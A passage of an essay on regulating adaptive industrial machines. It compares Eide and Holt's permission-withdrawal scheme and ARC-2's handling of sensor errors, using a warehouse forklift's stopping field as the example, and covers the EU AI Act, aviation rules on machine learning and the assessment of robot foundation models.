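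Under their scheme, a machine loses permissions automatically when its behaviour drifts too far, but a person has to confirm any extension of them. This suits the forklift, because lengthening the field is rarely dangerous, while shortening it often is. The scheme also treats withdrawing permission separately from physically stopping the machine. Before stopping, a robot lifting a patient out of bed should put the patient down safely, and a forklift with a raised load should lower it.

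Other parts fit the forklift less well. If the machine stays the same but its surroundings gradually change, Eide and Holt want the authority to review the certificate instead of restricting the machine. Suppose years of traffic polish the concrete until the trucks brake at 1.3 m/s² in the wet. The certificate needs a review, but people keep walking through the warehouse during it. Reducing the speed from 2 m/s to 1.88 m/s would make the old field long enough again, and there is no good reason to delay that until the review is finished.

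*ARC-2*'s treatment of single bad readings has a similar weakness. It bases what a machine may do on the worst behaviour the machine has shown, so one sensor error could restrict it for good. A fleet that makes 200,000 stops a day and gets one absurd reading per million stops would get one every five days. *ARC-2* therefore quarantines a single bad reading until a second one or a check of its origin confirms it, although an extreme deviation can still trigger an immediate restriction. For a stop function, it would be safer to lengthen the field after the first bad reading and shorten it again later if nothing confirms the reading. A second bad reading from the same wheel sensor shouldn't count as confirmation, because an attacker with a magnet can produce as many as they want.

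Eide and Holt recognise that attackers may target the monitoring itself, to hide real drift or to force dangerous stops. They leave open whether the withdrawal of permission is a safety function that needs a PL or SIL. For the forklift, the definition of a safety function gives a fairly clear answer. The withdrawal needs a rating if people depend on it to keep the field long enough, because its failure then increases a risk. It probably doesn't need one if a fixed scanner field protects them anyway.

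The proposal is not backed by experiments, simulations or tested thresholds, as its authors acknowledge. However, it addresses the legal duty in Article 72 of the AI Act for providers to evaluate the "continuous compliance" of high-risk systems after sale. This article is among those the Commission must carry over to machinery.

### Aviation and general-purpose robots

Aviation regulators have so far stayed close to the first policy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and leaves learning in operation for later. The joint draft on machine learning from SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, sets the same limit. An aircraft maker can still improve a model but must submit the new version as a design change.

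The 2026 amendment doesn't require aviation to go any further. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's technical requirements "into account", whereas its new machinery rules must reflect them. The European Union also set no deadline for aviation. Caution is easier for aviation than for a warehouse, because airlines already expect to wait for approved changes and forklifts don't polish runways as they do warehouse floors.

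Robotics is moving in the opposite direction. Developers of robot foundation models train one large model on data from many robots and tasks, so that a customer can adapt it to a new job with little effort. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 such models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best met only a fraction of the criteria, and models that were strong in one area were rarely strong in the others. The researchers used a language model to help make the 48,276 judgements, and checked them against those of experts.

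One ranking of control methods runs from fixed rules at the bottom to general-purpose robots at the top, and the last step up requires robots to adapt while they work. Easy adaptation is the main selling point of the models that control such robots, and also the main difficulty for an assessor. If 500 factories each adapt the same model to their own robots, an assessment of the original covers none of the 500 resulting versions. Each factory would need its own evidence that its robot still stops in time, unless a separate safety layer ensures this whatever the model has learned.
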